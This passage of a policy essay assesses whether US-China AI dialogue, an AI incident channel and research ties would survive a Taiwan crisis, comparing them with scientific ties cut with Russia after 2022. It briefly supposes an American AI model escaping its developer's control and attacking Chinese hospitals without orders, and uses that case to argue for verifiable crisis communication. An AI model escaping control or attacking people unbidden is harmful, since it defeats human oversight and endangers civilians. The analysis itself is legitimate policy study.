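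The incident channel could survive, because closing it would be a visible political act and leaving it open takes almost no effort. The Arctic states made a similar choice when they stopped attending Arctic Council meetings but did not leave the organisation. But a government can leave a channel open and still not answer, as Beijing did when it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The chance that either government would use the AI channel for a real warning in the first six months of a near-war is therefore perhaps one in four, much lower than the chance that the channel stays open. That estimate is hard to test because outsiders might never learn whether the channel was used.

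Unofficial dialogues need no agreement between governments, and organisers could move them to Singapore or hold them online. But they still need Chinese participants, most of whom work for universities or institutes that answer to the state. The Soviet Union let its scientists discuss arms control with Americans in 1981 because it wanted those discussions, and unofficial AI dialogues would depend on a similar decision by the Chinese government. The Russian treason trials also show how a government can end contact without banning it.

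Journals and conferences would probably keep accepting most Chinese papers, because nearly all of them kept accepting Russian papers. The exceptions would be papers from institutions under US financial sanctions. The US government imposed such sanctions on Skoltech and MIPT within six months of the invasion, and in a Taiwan crisis it could do the same to the Chinese universities with the closest ties to the military.

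### Differences between the two cases

The West armed Ukraine but did not fight Russia, so its response is a reasonable model for a near-war over Taiwan. In a direct war, the United States would be closer to the position of Ukraine, whose scientists called for a complete boycott and whose institutions stayed away from events that admitted Russians. Ukrainians and Russians did remain in the same large physics experiments, but AI has few collaborations in which hundreds of members need each other's work. This is mainly why the chances of survival in the table are so much lower for a war.

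Unlike Russia, China is also the scientific equal of the United States. Hardly anyone on the 2023 list of the most cited scientists worked mainly in Russia, while more than a thousand worked in mainland China. Cutting contact with China would therefore harm American science much more, which should make universities more reluctant to do it. It would also do less to hold China back, since Chinese researchers can replace many Western partners with colleagues at home. Security officials may instead conclude that a strong rival is the one most worth cutting off. That reasoning prevailed in the US–China science and technology agreement, which now excludes the fields where China is strongest.

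If Washington cut scientific ties with China, other countries would be less likely to follow than they were with Russia. The main Western democracies broke with Russian institutions within months of each other, while China and India did not. Many more countries would probably stay neutral in a break with China, and American and Chinese researchers could keep meeting at universities and conferences in those countries.

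AI also differs in that companies hold much of the most advanced knowledge. Ministries and funders could end most cooperation with Russia because they paid for it. They pay for little of the work at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and these companies have few formal ties across the Pacific to cut. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to sell their services in China. The lack of ties is a drawback in an emergency, because the incident channel connects governments rather than companies. If a US company's model escaped its control, the US government could warn Beijing only after the company had told it what happened.

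Much of the field's knowledge also crosses borders without any agreement. When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, researchers in California could download and study it the same day. A government can restrict its own people's use of such models, but it cannot easily recall them. A break in official ties would therefore harm knowledge of Chinese models less than losing Siberian field stations harmed knowledge of permafrost. American researchers would lose access to what Chinese laboratories do not publish, such as failed safety tests, near-accidents and plans. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that several former US officials gave this as a reason for Washington to hold AI talks, which they considered a source of insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

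### The pessimistic reading

By the five conditions, official contact on AI looks more like MIT's partnership with Skoltech than like the space station. Either government can end it alone. It rests on statements by two leaders, and no treaty would keep it going if they fell out. Neither side needs the other to keep a machine running. AI is also closer to military use than particle physics or fusion. Separating technical work from politics saved the Arctic Council's working groups, but the AI talks lack that separation because the treasury secretary and trade negotiators lead them.

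Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. That probably rules out a joint institution with its own staff and budget, which would be harder to dissolve than a series of meetings.

However, a crisis could end a smaller share of US–China research ties than it did in Russia's case. Much of the cooperation that Russia and Europe had built up over the thirty years before 2022 had never faced a serious test. American and Chinese researchers have worked under export controls, visa refusals and security investigations for most of the past decade, so the ties that remain may be more resilient.

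### Whether shared danger could replace shared hardware

Optimists think, with some evidence, that fear of AI could keep the two governments working together, as the space station did for NASA and Roscosmos. In DigiChina, Lee attributes part of the momentum behind the May agreement to Mythos, a powerful model that the American company Anthropic had given only a limited release. Chinese officials at first dismissed its abilities as hype, then began to worry that such systems would expose China's telecommunications and infrastructure to attack. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues in the same forum that Mythos is a reason for crisis channels and cooperation on defence. Fudan University (2026) also called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

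Bessent has made a similar argument from the American side. AsiaOne quotes him saying that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". In that view, each country keeps a human in charge for its own safety and would still want to in a war.

The International Space Station is an imperfect comparison for AI, because NASA and Roscosmos depend on each other to run it from day to day, while neither the United States nor China needs the other's daily help to make its own AI systems safer. Each can test its models and secure its networks alone, and may feel safer doing so in secret.

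Lee's account also suggests that Beijing is worried about what the United States could do to China with such a model. In a war, that worry would give Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible, because reporting a flaw in its own AI system would show its enemy where to attack.

The optimists have a stronger case on systems that nobody controls. If an American model began attacking Chinese hospitals without orders, both governments would want Beijing to know that the attack was not deliberate. Washington would most need to send that message during a war, when a mistake could lead to escalation. But Beijing would also find it hardest to believe then, since a government that had ordered the attack would have every reason to call it an accident. To be convincing, the message would need technical evidence that Chinese specialists could check, and they would have to know in advance what to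 look for. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could help if it happens before a crisis.

The planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries may matter more than the AI channel. ABC News reported in September that the governments had agreed to sign it. Military officers would be the first to see an unexplained attack, and they would probably still have a reason to talk after civilian contacts stopped.

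### How much one case can predict

The same invasion broke or strained all nine ties in the table, and many of the same governments made the decisions within a few weeks, so the ties are not independent tests. Nine cases are also too few to separate five conditions properly. The station had lives at stake, little military value, and technical work that was easy to keep apart from politics, and any of these could have helped to save it. The best comparison is between CERN's two agreements, because the same states voted under the same rule, but JINR differed from Russia's own institutes in its membership as well as its legal status.

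The response to one crisis can be a poor guide to the response to the next. In the years after Russia annexed Crimea, CERN, MIT and the Arctic states all signed new agreements with Russia or its institutions. A prediction based on that period would have been wrong about how all three responded to the 2022 invasion. The response to a Taiwan crisis could differ just as much from the response in 2022, and could be harsher or milder, depending on who fired first and how many people died.

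China suspended climate talks and military channels with the US in August 2022. The climate talks resumed about three months later, after Biden and Xi met, but the military channels did not resume until November 2023. The Arctic Council also brought back its experts before its officials. These are only two cases, but both suggest that technical talks on a shared problem restart first. The US–China case also suggests that the two countries' leaders have to meet before such talks can restart.

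The prediction about the AI dialogue is the best supported, because governments suspended similar official contacts in 1980, in 2014 and twice in 2022. The estimates for the incident channel and for a direct war rest on much less evidence, because no two countries have yet had an AI incident channel and no nuclear powers have fought a major war against each other.
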